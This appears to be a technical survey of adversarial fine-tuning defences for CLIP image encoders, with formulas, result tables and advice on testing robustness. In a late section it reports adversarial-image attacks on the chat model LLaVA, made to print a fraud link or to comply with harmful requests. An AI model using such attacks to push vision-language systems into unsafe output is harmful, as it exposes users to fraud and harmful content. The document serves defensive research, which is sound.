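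The factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, softens the target. Cui and colleagues set it to 0.4 and raised the multiplier $1/\tau$ from CLIP's 100 to 180, so the target's multiplier is 0.4 × 180 = 72. For the invented Siamese picture with cosines of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22, the target is 88.6% Siamese, 10.2% Birman and 1.2% Ragdoll, whereas a class label would give 100%, 0% and 0%. AGFT's loss needs the list of class names but no labels for individual images.

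The model being trained uses the full multiplier of 180, so it can match the target only by shrinking the gaps between its cosines to 0.4 times their original size. Cui and colleagues measured a ratio close to this, 0.39, as the gap between an image's highest and average cosine fell from 0.075 in the original CLIP to 0.029 after AGFT. Average confidence on clean images fell from 63.5% to 23.7%, so a program that relies on CLIP's confidence scores would need new thresholds.

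Most of AGFT's benefit over TeCoA comes from replacing the labels. With CLIP's original temperature and no softening, AGFT averaged 60.97% on clean images and 45.07% under PGD, compared with 56.93% and 38.51% for TeCoA. Adding softening and the new temperature raised AGFT's averages to 61.35% and 46.57%.

Cui and colleagues trained four methods on ImageNet with two attack steps at 1/255 and tested them with a 20-step PGD attack. The averages below separate ImageNet from the other 14 datasets.

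| Model | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, other 14 | Robust, ImageNet | Robust, other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 59.5% | 66.7% | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| TeCoA | 63.5% | 56.5% | 41.3% | 38.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 53.6% | 59.6% | 35.1% | 42.1% |
| TGA-ZSR | 71.0% | 53.9% | 52.8% | 40.0% |
| AGFT | 60.1% | 61.4% | 45.0% | 46.7% |

TGA-ZSR fits ImageNet most closely and has the lowest clean accuracy on other datasets. Its attention maps involve only the description of the correct class, so they do little to preserve an image's relation to other texts. PMG-AFT and AGFT use the original CLIP's predictions over all classes, and they do better on other datasets than on ImageNet.

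AGFT's lead over TeCoA is smaller under AutoAttack. AGFT's accuracy falls from 46.57% to 42.81%, while TeCoA's falls only from 38.51% to 37.01%. Part of the reason may be that AGFT's smaller gaps between cosines spread PGD's gradient over many wrong classes, while AutoAttack includes an attack that targets specific wrong classes.

All four methods still reduce clean accuracy on some datasets. On EuroSAT, whose satellite images look little like ImageNet's photographs, they lowered it from 45.4% to between 24.8% and 27.2%.

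### More descriptions per class

If a single short description causes part of the overfitting, richer text should help. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, in *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, wrote 20 variants of each class description, such as "Here is a picture of a [class]", and 20 negated ones. They also made 20 altered versions of each image. The loss compares the directions in which the two sets of embeddings vary:

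$$d^2(\Sigma,\Sigma')=\big\|(I-\Sigma)^{\eta}-(I-\Sigma')^{\eta}\big\|_F^2$$

$\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ are the covariance matrices of the image and text embeddings, and $\eta$ is 10. A direction that accounts for a fifth of the variation in a set contributes $0.8^{10}$, or 0.11, to that set's matrix, while a direction with no variation contributes 1. The distance is therefore small when the images and texts vary along the same directions.

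The model averaged 61.70% on clean images and 42.18% under AutoAttack. A version that compared the images' directions with each text embedding separately and averaged the distances reached 59.38% and 38.67%. Using just the closest text embedding in that version gave 58.86% and 38.25%, so comparing with all the wordings added only about half a point. The larger gain came from treating the texts, like the images, as a set with its own directions of variation. Training with the formula above took 96.0 minutes per epoch, compared with 171.5 for an exact calculation of the directions, and gave a more robust model.

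### Class hierarchies

Dong and colleagues instead added broader categories. In their hierarchy for ImageNet, a Siamese cat is also a domestic cat, a cat and a feline. The model has to match an image to its category at up to five levels, and the more specific levels carry more weight.

They placed the embeddings in hyperbolic space, which suits trees because it has far more room near its edge than at its centre. In the Poincaré ball, the version they used, a point at radius $\rho$ is $2\,\mathrm{artanh}\,\rho$ from the centre, which gives 1.1 at a radius of 0.5, 2.9 at 0.9 and 5.3 at 0.99. Broad categories can sit near the centre, with many specific ones well separated near the edge.

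The hierarchy by itself contributed little. In ordinary space, adding it to TeCoA raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.62% to 38.16%. Further adjustments, including a separate temperature for each level, raised this to 39.90%, while the hyperbolic version reached 42.72%. In another experiment, assigning the wrong broader categories to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes lowered AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet only from 44.59% to 43.10%. The geometry seems to matter more than the categories, but the supplement does not include the test that would settle the question, a hyperbolic model without a hierarchy.

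The hierarchy paper also tested two simple ways to shorten training. Using two attack steps instead of three cut an epoch from 73.1 to 53.9 minutes and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.22 points. Training for five epochs instead of ten lowered the same accuracy by 0.47 points. Either time saving would be worth the small loss in accuracy for most defenders.

### TRAG: choosing which changes to penalise

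PMG-AFT and AGFT preserve predictions, while other methods preserve the image embeddings themselves. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, describe both as penalties on drift. Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the new model's embedding of the adversarial image and the original model's embedding of the clean one, both scaled to length 1. The penalty has the form

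$$\Delta r^{\top}M\,\Delta r$$

and the matrix $M$ determines how much each direction of drift costs.

If $M$ is the identity matrix, drift costs the same in every direction. Matching the predictions corresponds, for small drifts, to a matrix proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,(s_i-s_j)(s_i-s_j)^{\top}$$

where $s_i$ is the text embedding of class $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability under the original CLIP. For the Siamese picture, with probabilities of 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, the pair Siamese–Birman gets about 20 times the weight of Siamese–Ragdoll. Drift that leaves the picture's relation to all three breeds unchanged costs nothing, even if it would matter for a description of the sofa.

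TRAG tries to protect descriptions outside the class list as well. Before training, it measures how the text embedding of each ImageNet class name moves when its word vectors change slightly. Directions in which the text moves easily get a higher penalty, on the assumption that they correspond to changes in meaning. If $J_j$ is the matrix of these responses for class name $j$, which has $n_j$ tokens, its contribution is

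$$W_j=\big(J_jJ_j^{\top}/n_j\big)^{1/2}.$$

For each image, the program averages these matrices, giving more weight to names with higher probability under the original CLIP, and rescales the result to a fixed total. The full loss is TeCoA plus 15 times the drift penalty.

Cui, Guan and Zhang trained on ImageNet with five attack steps at 2/255. They tested on 16 datasets with two of the attacks in AutoAttack. TRAG averaged 59.60% accuracy on clean images and 35.09% under attack, compared with 56.35% and 33.60% for AGFT and 49.20% and 26.33% for TeCoA. Without ImageNet, the training dataset, TRAG's lead over AGFT in robust accuracy falls from 1.5 points to 1.0.

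Each of those rival methods used its own training settings. A separate comparison changed only the penalty:

| Penalty | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every direction | 58.69% | 34.44% |
| Matching predictions | 54.81% | 34.91% |
| TRAG, matrices assigned to the wrong class names | 58.83% | 34.76% |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% |

Training with the simplest penalty produced a more robust model than AGFT did with its own settings. Most of TRAG's lead over older methods therefore comes from limiting drift at all, or from the training settings. The text responses add less than one point on either measure.

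### Comparing the reported results

The figures in the next table come from each method's own paper, except TeCoA's, which come from the AGFT paper. All the models use ViT-B/32, images of 224 by 224 pixels and a budget of 1/255 in both training and testing. The robust figures are for AutoAttack, except TRAG's, which are for two of the attacks in AutoAttack.

| Method | Training images | Attack steps in training | Clean | Robust |
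|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | Tiny-ImageNet | 2 or 10 | 55.71% | 17.91% |
| TGA-ZSR | Tiny-ImageNet | 2 | 56.44% | 30.86% |
| Comp-TGA | Tiny-ImageNet | 2 | 55.44% | 31.41% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 2 | 56.93% | 37.01% |
| AGFT | ImageNet | 2 | 61.35% | 42.81% |
| Subspace alignment | ImageNet | 3 | 61.70% | 42.18% |
| Class hierarchy | ImageNet | 3 | 62.14% | 42.72% |
| TRAG | ImageNet | 5 | 63.66% | 44.39% |

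The Tiny-ImageNet results are not comparable with the ImageNet ones, and the clean and robust figures for TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA come from models with different values of $\beta$. AGFT, subspace alignment and the class hierarchy are tested on the same 15 datasets and score within a point of each other on both clean and robust accuracy, despite their different designs. A defender could reasonably choose AGFT because it is the simplest of the three.

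TRAG's test replaces one dataset with two variants of ImageNet. This seems to make little difference, since AGFT scores 60.94% on clean images and 43.18% under attack, close to the results in its own paper. TRAG scores 2.7 and 1.2 points higher, respectively.

Retrained baselines are less dependable, even within one research group. At 4/255, Cui and colleagues reported 34.58% clean and 5.18% robust accuracy for PMG-AFT in the AGFT paper, but 42.01% and 17.59% in the later TRAG paper. The change of test is unlikely to explain this, because TeCoA's robust accuracy was 13.22% in one paper and 13.95% in the other. PMG-AFT therefore looks much less robust than TeCoA in the AGFT paper but more robust in the TRAG paper.

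### Using the encoder for captions

An image encoder can also supply the visual input to a chatbot. In the TRAG paper, Cui and colleagues put fine-tuned encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that answers questions about images, without training LLaVA further. They used a larger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, and attacked the images at 2/255. The table gives CIDEr scores under the stronger of the two attacks. CIDEr measures how closely captions match human-written ones.

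| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 101.9 | 40.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 93.1 | 35.8 |
| TGA-ZSR | 100.1 | 42.1 |
| AGFT | 102.9 | 38.4 |
| FARE (no class labels) | 115.7 | 70.1 |
| TRAG | 116.2 | 73.5 |

PMG-AFT and AGFT improve on TeCoA in classification but not in captioning under attack. Both preserve an image's relation to the 1,000 ImageNet class names, but a caption also depends on colours, numbers and actions. FARE and TRAG limit drift in the embedding more broadly, and captions made with their encoders are much better on both clean and attacked images. A defender who wants one encoder for several kinds of task should therefore test it on more than classification, where these methods differ much less.

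## Adversarial training without class labels

Adversarial training needs a target for every altered picture, but the target doesn't have to be a class label. AGFT uses CLIP's predictions instead, though it still needs a list of class names. FARE, whose encoder did well in the captioning test, needs neither labels nor class names, because its target is the embedding that the original CLIP gives to the unaltered picture.

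### FARE: keeping the original embedding

FARE, which *Robust CLIP* introduced, stands for "fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings". Let $f_0$ be the original image encoder, which stays frozen, and $f_\theta$ the copy in training. The loss for a picture $x$ is

$$L(\theta;x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f_\theta(z)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

For each batch, the frozen encoder first embeds the clean images, and these embeddings serve as targets. PGD then changes the pixels to move the embeddings from the encoder being trained as far as possible from the targets, and the training step updates that encoder's weights to bring its embeddings back towards them. Training does not use the text encoder.

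At the start of training, the two encoders are identical, so the loss and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered picture. An attack that began there would have no direction to follow, so it needs a random starting point.

The clean picture is one of the permitted values of $z$, so the maximum is at least the distance between the two encoders' embeddings of that picture. Lowering the loss therefore also keeps clean embeddings close to the originals.

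*Robust CLIP* includes a proof that this protects CLIP's relation to text. For any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(f_\theta(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|_2}{\max(\|f_0(x)\|_2,\|f_\theta(x)\|_2)} .$$

Suppose an embedding has length 10 and training moves it by 0.05 (invented figures). No cosine can then change by more than 0.01. The Siamese cat's lead of 0.03 over "Birman" could shrink only to 0.01, so the prediction would stay the same. The inequality holds for any two embeddings, so it also applies to an attacked picture that the new encoder keeps within 0.05 of its original embedding. Real models don't keep every attacked picture that close, since attacks still lower their accuracy.

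The bound covers every possible text, whereas TeCoA trains only on the 1,000 ImageNet descriptions. TeCoA's loss also depends only on cosines, so it does not constrain an embedding's length. This does not harm zero-shot classification, but larger models that take their visual input from CLIP use the embedding without normalising its length.

FARE, which doesn't use labels, takes slightly more computation than TeCoA, which does. With ten attack steps, FARE takes 24 units of computation per picture and TeCoA takes 23, because FARE's frozen encoder also has to embed the clean picture. The attack accounts for 20 units in both. *Robust CLIP* reports training for two epochs on ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP itself. Counting passes through the image encoder gives a similar figure of 0.16%: 2.6 million pictures at 24 units each, against 12.8 billion at 3 units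 each for CLIP.

### Accuracy with and without labels

In the main comparison, both methods train ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with ten attack steps. The robustness figures are for two of the attacks in AutoAttack.

| Encoder and training budget | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, other 13 | Robust at 2/255, other 13 | Robust at 4/255, ImageNet | Robust at 4/255, other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
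| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 16.6% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

On datasets outside the training set, FARE's clean accuracy is about seven points higher than TeCoA's. TeCoA benefits from its class labels on ImageNet itself, where it is 11 points more robust than FARE at the larger budget, even when both methods train for that budget.

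FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. FARE scored 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what a model would score by giving every image the same answer. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

Three other papers compare the same two methods. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) uses ViT-B/16 and ImageNet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing and colleagues) uses ViT-B/32 and ImageNet, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ViT-B/32 and Tiny-ImageNet. The averages below leave out the training dataset. The last row is for a 100-step PGD attack, and the other rows are for all or part of AutoAttack.

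| Encoder and training images | Attack in training and budget in testing | TeCoA, clean / robust | FARE, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 10 steps, 4/255 | 54.2% / 31.9% | 61.1% / 32.4% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10 steps, 4/255 | 43.3% / 21.8% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 2 steps, 1/255 | 51.4% / 32.2% | 59.5% / 21.0% |
| ViT-B/32, Tiny-ImageNet | 2 steps, 1/255 | 43.1% / 26.0% | 58.7% / 17.9% |

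FARE has the higher clean accuracy in every comparison. It is about as robust as TeCoA after training against ten-step attacks, but 8 to 11 points less robust after training against two-step ones. The number of steps may be the reason, because a label gives the attack a clear direction from the first step, while FARE's attack starts close to the point where its loss is flattest. The budgets, encoders and learning rates also differ, so the table doesn't establish this. But if it is the reason, training without labels takes more computation, because FARE would need 24 units per picture to match what TeCoA achieves with 7.

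### Captions instead of class names

A caption gives the attack something to aim at without anyone having to assign a class. Waseda and colleagues had InternVL-2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images, describe every ImageNet picture in up to 50 words. That is roughly the most that CLIP's text encoder can take in. Their method, QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), adds a caption term to FARE's loss:

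$$\big\|f_\theta(z_i)-f_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2-\lambda\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(z_i),g(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(z_i),g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $t_i$ is the caption of picture $i$, the sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and $\lambda$ is 10. The attack raises this loss and the update lowers it.

To see what different attacks damage, Waseda and colleagues ran them on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the cosine similarity of the results to three things:

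| Attack | Clean picture | Class description | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| QT-AFT | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

TeCoA's attack mostly removes the class and leaves much of the caption intact, so training an encoder against it does less to protect the rest of the image's content. FARE's attack moves the embedding furthest, but some of that movement has little to do with anything a caption would mention.

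In the ViT-B/16 comparison, QT-AFT averaged 51.6% accuracy on clean images and 25.8% under AutoAttack, 1.3 and 3.4 points above FARE. When class descriptions replaced the captions, the same loss gave 49.7% and 23.3%, so most of the gain in robustness comes from the captions rather than from adding a second loss term.

On ViT-L/14, QT-AFT appears slightly less robust than FARE, with an average of 24.7% compared with 25.5%. The difference again comes from PCAM, where FARE scored 48.0% both with and without an attack, while QT-AFT fell from 60.7% to 28.4% under attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT is ahead by 0.8 points.

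Waseda and colleagues also removed words from the captions to find out which ones matter. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered average robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%, and removing nouns lowered it to 23.2%. Keeping only the nouns barely lowered it, to 25.6%. On the texture dataset, whose class names are adjectives such as "striped", removing nouns instead raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%. However, all of QT-AFT's scores on this dataset are consistent with a sample of 96 pictures, in which case the improvement is six pictures.

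Generating captions with a model saves human labour but takes computation. By a rough count, a model with eight billion weights needs about 1.1 trillion operations to write a 50-word caption, plus more to process the picture. Two epochs of training on that picture, with a ten-step attack on ViT-B/16, take about 1.7 trillion. Captioning may therefore take as much computation as the training, but a defender can reuse the captions in later runs. With a captioning model a quarter of the size, QT-AFT's averages fell only slightly, to 50.9% clean and 24.7% robust.

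### Several descriptions per class

SAFT (semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning) also takes its text from a language model, but the text describes classes rather than individual pictures, so SAFT still needs a class label for each picture to select the right descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues started from the finding that the usual attack often makes an image less similar to one description of its class but not to others. They made adversarial images of six kinds of animal by lowering the images' similarity to "a photo of a [class]", then measured their similarity to fuller descriptions of the same animals. Only 64.8% of the images had become less similar to the fuller descriptions, and only 28.6% had by a measure that also compares separate patches of the image with the text.

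In the version called SAFT-L, a language model answers the question "What does a [class] look like?" several times. The program keeps the five answers closest to the class name in CLIP's text embedding, which is meant to discard invented details. The attack then lowers the average similarity to all five. This average can be written as

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(f(x),g(t_k)\big)=\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}\cdot\bar g,\qquad \bar g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{g(t_k)}{\|g(t_k)\|},$$

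so attacking five descriptions at once is the same as attacking their mean embedding. A program could compute that mean before training, and the attack would then take no longer than usual.

In practice SAFT was slower, probably because Zhang and colleagues combined it with TGA-ZSR's loss, which adds attention maps. An epoch on Tiny-ImageNet took 1,098 seconds on one A100 GPU, compared with 786 for TGA-ZSR, and memory use rose from 21 to 39 GB. These times don't include writing the descriptions. SAFT-L used descriptions that were already public, while SAFT-M generated them with GPT-4o-mini from five sample pictures per class. The amount of text grows with the number of classes, not the number of pictures, so generating it takes far less work than captioning all of ImageNet.

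SAFT-L averaged 55.3% accuracy on clean images and 35.4% under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 54.6% and 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. Its lead was 3.9 points under PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack (30.1% compared with 28.9%). Filtering the descriptions contributed 1.7 points under PGD.

The reported gain over FARE on ViT-L/14 is ten points, but the table it comes from contains errors. On three of the 15 datasets, SAFT-L's accuracy under attack matches its clean accuracy to two decimal places. Its listed accuracies under attack also average 55.7%, not the printed 53.5%, so someone probably copied three clean scores into the wrong row.

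### AdvFLYP: training on web pictures and their captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures paired with text from the internet. Xing and colleagues therefore took one million random pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection, and continued this training with adversarial versions of the pictures. They call the method AdvFLYP, for "adversarially finetune like you pretrain".

Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between adversarial picture $i$ and text $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs. The loss is

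$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term is small when each picture is closest to its own text, and the second is small when each text is closest to its own picture. For each picture, the other 255 texts in the batch serve as the wrong classes. The attack has to change all the pictures together because the second term lets it raise the loss for one text by moving another text's picture towards it.

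Web text often describes its picture poorly, and attacks based on it can distort the embeddings badly. The full version of AdvFLYP adds two kinds of penalty to limit this distortion. The feature penalty measures how far the new encoder's embeddings of the adversarial pictures are from its own embeddings of the clean pictures and from the original CLIP's embeddings of the adversarial pictures. The prediction penalty is the same as PMG-AFT's, except that it uses the texts in the batch instead of class names.

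The averages below cover 14 datasets, with ViT-B/32 and two attack steps at 1/255. ImageNet is not among them.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| With feature penalty | 57.50% | 35.01% |
| With prediction penalty | 53.86% | 37.40% |
| With both | 55.84% | 37.74% |

The feature penalty preserves clean accuracy and the prediction penalty adds robustness. On ImageNet, though, AdvFLYP does worse than methods trained on ImageNet labels. The full version reached 31.2% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, while PMG-AFT reached 39.4%.

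AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in its loss, text and pictures, and Xing and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate the effects of these differences. When they used the contrastive loss on ImageNet with ordinary class descriptions, accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.2%, slightly below TeCoA's. The contrastive loss treats two pictures of the same class as a mismatch, and a random batch of 256 ImageNet pictures contains about 33 such pairs. When they captioned ImageNet with another image-describing model and added both penalties, accuracy was 36.9%. Most of AdvFLYP's lead over PMG-AFT therefore seems to come from having a separate text for each picture, since the web pictures added only 0.8 points.

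They may matter more for clean accuracy. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean web pairs, with no attack, its average accuracy barely changed, from 62.0% to 62.1%. Fine-tuning on 100,000 labelled ImageNet pictures lowered it to 60.5%.

Training on more pairs steadily improved both measures. With 100,000 pairs, the full version averaged 53.7% on clean images and 31.8% under AutoAttack, making it less robust than PMG-AFT trained on all of ImageNet. With a million pairs, it reached 55.8% and 37.7%. Xing and colleagues stopped at a million to limit training time, and expect further gains from a larger set. The web has plenty more pairs, so the limit is computation. By the same count as before, the full version takes about 11 units per picture, the same as PMG-AFT, plus one pass through the text encoder for each caption.

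Compared with batches of 256, batches of 512 and 1,024 raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness, while smaller batches lowered both. Xing and colleagues suggest that two attack steps are too few to find strong perturbations for so many images at once. Training the text encoder as well lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 33.9%.

AdvFLYP still uses class labels to decide when to stop training. Xing and colleagues tested the model on the labelled Tiny-ImageNet dataset after each epoch and stopped when robustness had not improved for ten epochs.

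### ΔCLIP: adversarial training from the beginning

All the methods so far repair a model that OpenAI had already trained on clean pictures. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained a new image encoder on adversarial pictures from the start. They used DataComp-1B, which contains about a billion web pictures with text, and mixed the original text equally with model-written captions. They first trained the text encoder on clean data, then froze it.

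Three stages keep the cost down:

| Stage | Picture size | Patches | Attack steps | Units per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 64 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 256 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 576 | 4 | 11 |

The last column is calculated from the compute formula. Ordinary training takes 3 units, so the attacks multiply the compute by 2.3 to 3.7. A picture in the third stage takes about 14 times as much compute as one in the first because it has more patches, so it makes sense to do most of the training on small pictures.

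Training ΔCLIP still takes far more computation than fine-tuning. ΔCLIP uses ViT-H/14, which has about twice as many weights as ViT-L/14. A single pass through a billion images at the smallest size would take about 60 times as much computation as FARE's entire run.

The next table compares results on ImageNet and on five datasets that show its classes in other kinds of pictures, such as sketches. The attack budget is 4/255, which TeCoA and FARE also used in training.

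| Encoder | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, other 5 | Robust, ImageNet | Robust, other 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.6% | 74.0% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 74.9% | 50.4% | 42.5% | 24.6% |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 70.8% | 53.3% | 35.4% | 21.4% |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 74.8% | 67.1% | 60.0% | 50.6% |

ΔCLIP is twice as robust as the fine-tuned encoders on the other datasets and keeps most of CLIP's clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that it leads by about 70 points under attack on photographs of car models.

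Not all of this comes from adversarial pre-training. ΔCLIP also uses a larger encoder, larger input images and newer training data than TeCoA and FARE. It classifies clean sketches better than undefended CLIP (68.3% against 61.0%), which adversarial training alone would hardly explain. A fairer test would apply FARE to a ViT-H/14 pre-trained on clean DataComp images.

### The methods side by side

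The raw scores are hard to compare because the encoders and budgets differ, but each paper also reports results for TeCoA. The last two columns give each method's lead over TeCoA, in percentage points, on datasets outside the training set.

| Method | Labels needed | Training pictures | Attack steps | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | None | 1.28 million, 2 epochs | 10 | +6.9 | +0.5 |
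| QT-AFT | None, but generated captions | 1.28 million, 2 epochs | 10 | +8.3 | +4.0 |
| SAFT-L | Class labels and descriptions | 100,000, 10 epochs | 2 | +12.2 | +6.4 |
| AdvFLYP, full | None for training, but web text | 1 million, over 10 epochs | 2 | +4.5 | +5.6 |
| ΔCLIP | None, but web text and captions | About 1 billion | 2 to 4 | +16.7 | +26.0 |

SAFT-L has a large lead over TeCoA partly because TeCoA does poorly when trained on Tiny-ImageNet. TGA-ZSR, on which SAFT-L builds, already had most of that lead. ΔCLIP's figures benefit from its larger encoder.

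### Reusing a robust encoder in larger models

OpenFlamingo, like LLaVA, is a language model that gets its visual input from CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. Because FARE keeps the embeddings of clean images close to the originals, a defender can put the FARE encoder into either model without retraining anything else. *Robust CLIP* reports tests of this substitution on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The averages below combine CIDEr scores for captions with percentages of correct answers, so they are useful only for comparing encoders.

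| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

As in classification, FARE's main advantage is on clean images. LLaVA also mentioned fewer objects that were not there with FARE than with TeCoA. On a test of such errors, where higher scores are better, it scored 84.5 with the original encoder, 80.8 with FARE at 2/255 and 75.9 with TeCoA.

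An attacker may want LLaVA to print a particular sentence, such as one with a link to a fraudulent website. The researchers tried six sentences on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 attack steps at 4/255. The attack succeeded every time with the original encoder and never with the FARE or TeCoA encoders trained at 4/255. With the encoders trained at 2/255, it succeeded in three of 150 attempts against FARE and five of 150 against TeCoA. Making a model print an exact sentence is much harder than making it give a wrong answer, so these results are consistent with the low scores in the table.

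A robust encoder also gives some protection against pictures designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At a budget of 16/255, such pictures raised the number of successful requests from 12 to 24 out of 40 with the original encoder, but only from 13 to 15 with FARE. At 64/255, the number with FARE rose to 23. *Robust CLIP* describes this test as preliminary, since stronger attacks may exist. The encoder also can't help with harmful requests that LLaVA would grant without an attack.

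Wang and colleagues also trained the chat model adversarially. LLaVA normally learns from pictures with questions and answers, by predicting each word of the answer from the words before it. In adversarial training, PGD changes the picture to make the correct next word less likely, and the update trains the model to predict that word despite the change. This requires answers instead of class labels. Each attack step also takes more computation, because the gradient has to pass through the language model before it reaches the picture.

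This second round of training, which started from ΔCLIP, made LLaVA more robust than changing the encoder alone, especially against strong attacks. Together the two rounds improved on earlier defences by about 30 points in captioning and 20 in question answering. When Wang and colleagues tried the same training with the original CLIP encoder, the model collapsed completely. Attacks on the successfully trained model sometimes produced images containing readable text instead of invisible noise.

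## Testing whether the trained model is robust

Published scores for the same defence vary a great deal. At a budget of 4/255, CLIP fine-tuned with the TeCoA loss averages 31.9% robust accuracy outside its training dataset in *Robust CLIP*, 21.8% in tests by Waseda and colleagues, and 8.5% in tests by Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, a paper about a test-time defence. The encoders explain part of this, because the three studies used ViT-L/14, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. The rest depends on the training data, the training settings and the attack, so a defender should test their own model before trusting it:

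1. Fix the threat model, meaning what the attacker can change, by how much, and what they know.
2. Attack the complete defended system, with any prompts in place.
3. Run PGD with more and more steps until accuracy stops falling.
4. Run AutoAttack.
5. Report clean and robust accuracy side by side for each dataset, including several that look unlike the training data.
6. Repeat the test at a larger budget than the one used in training.

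### Fixing the threat model

An attack's strength depends on the image resolution as well as the perturbation budget. *Robust CLIP* evaluates CIFAR10 pictures at their original 32 by 32 pixels, which gives the attacker 3,072 values to change. If the picture is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels before the attack, the attacker has 49 times as many. Both tests would appear in a results table as "CIFAR10 at 4/255", even though the second attacker is stronger.

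The defender should also assume that the attacker knows the model's weights and any learned prompt, because otherwise the test partly measures how well these are kept secret.

Strong attacks are slow, so *Robust CLIP* measures robustness on only 1,000 images per dataset. At 40% accuracy, the margin of error is about three points. A lead of one or two points on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust than another, although an average over 13 datasets is accurate to within a point.

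### Attacking the whole defended system

Making adversarial pictures once, against the original CLIP, and reusing them on every defended model saves time, but the results are weak evidence of robustness. *Robust CLIP* includes such a test with the chat model LLaVA, using the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. LLaVA's captions scored 105.3 on photographs attacked through the original encoder, about the same as on clean photographs (102.4). When the attack used the FARE encoder's own gradients, the score fell to 40.9.

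When testing a prompt defence, the attack's gradient has to pass through the learned border, tokens or words. Chen and colleagues' class-wise prompts seemed robust until Xu and colleagues attacked the prompted image. Test-time defences need attacks adapted to the extra computation they perform on each image.

### Using enough steps

The number of steps an attack needs depends on its goal. *Robust CLIP* reports an attack meant to make undefended LLaVA print a chosen sentence, at a budget of 2/255. The attack always succeeded with 10,000 steps, but with 500 it succeeded in only 89 of 150 attempts. Testing with only 500 steps would therefore have made a model with no defence appear to resist about 40% of attacks.

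An attack that breaks the undefended model may still be too weak to test a defended one. The same paper compares an older and a newer attack on captions from OpenFlamingo at 4/255. The older attack lowered the undefended model's score to 2.9 and the newer one lowered it to 1.1. With the FARE encoder, however, the older attack left a score of 55.6 and the newer one left 21.7.

The newer attack was also faster, taking 40 minutes instead of about five hours. It first attacks each picture in 16-bit arithmetic, using several correct captions in turn. It stops attacking a picture once that picture's score is low enough, then runs the slower 32-bit attack only on the remaining pictures.

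### AutoAttack

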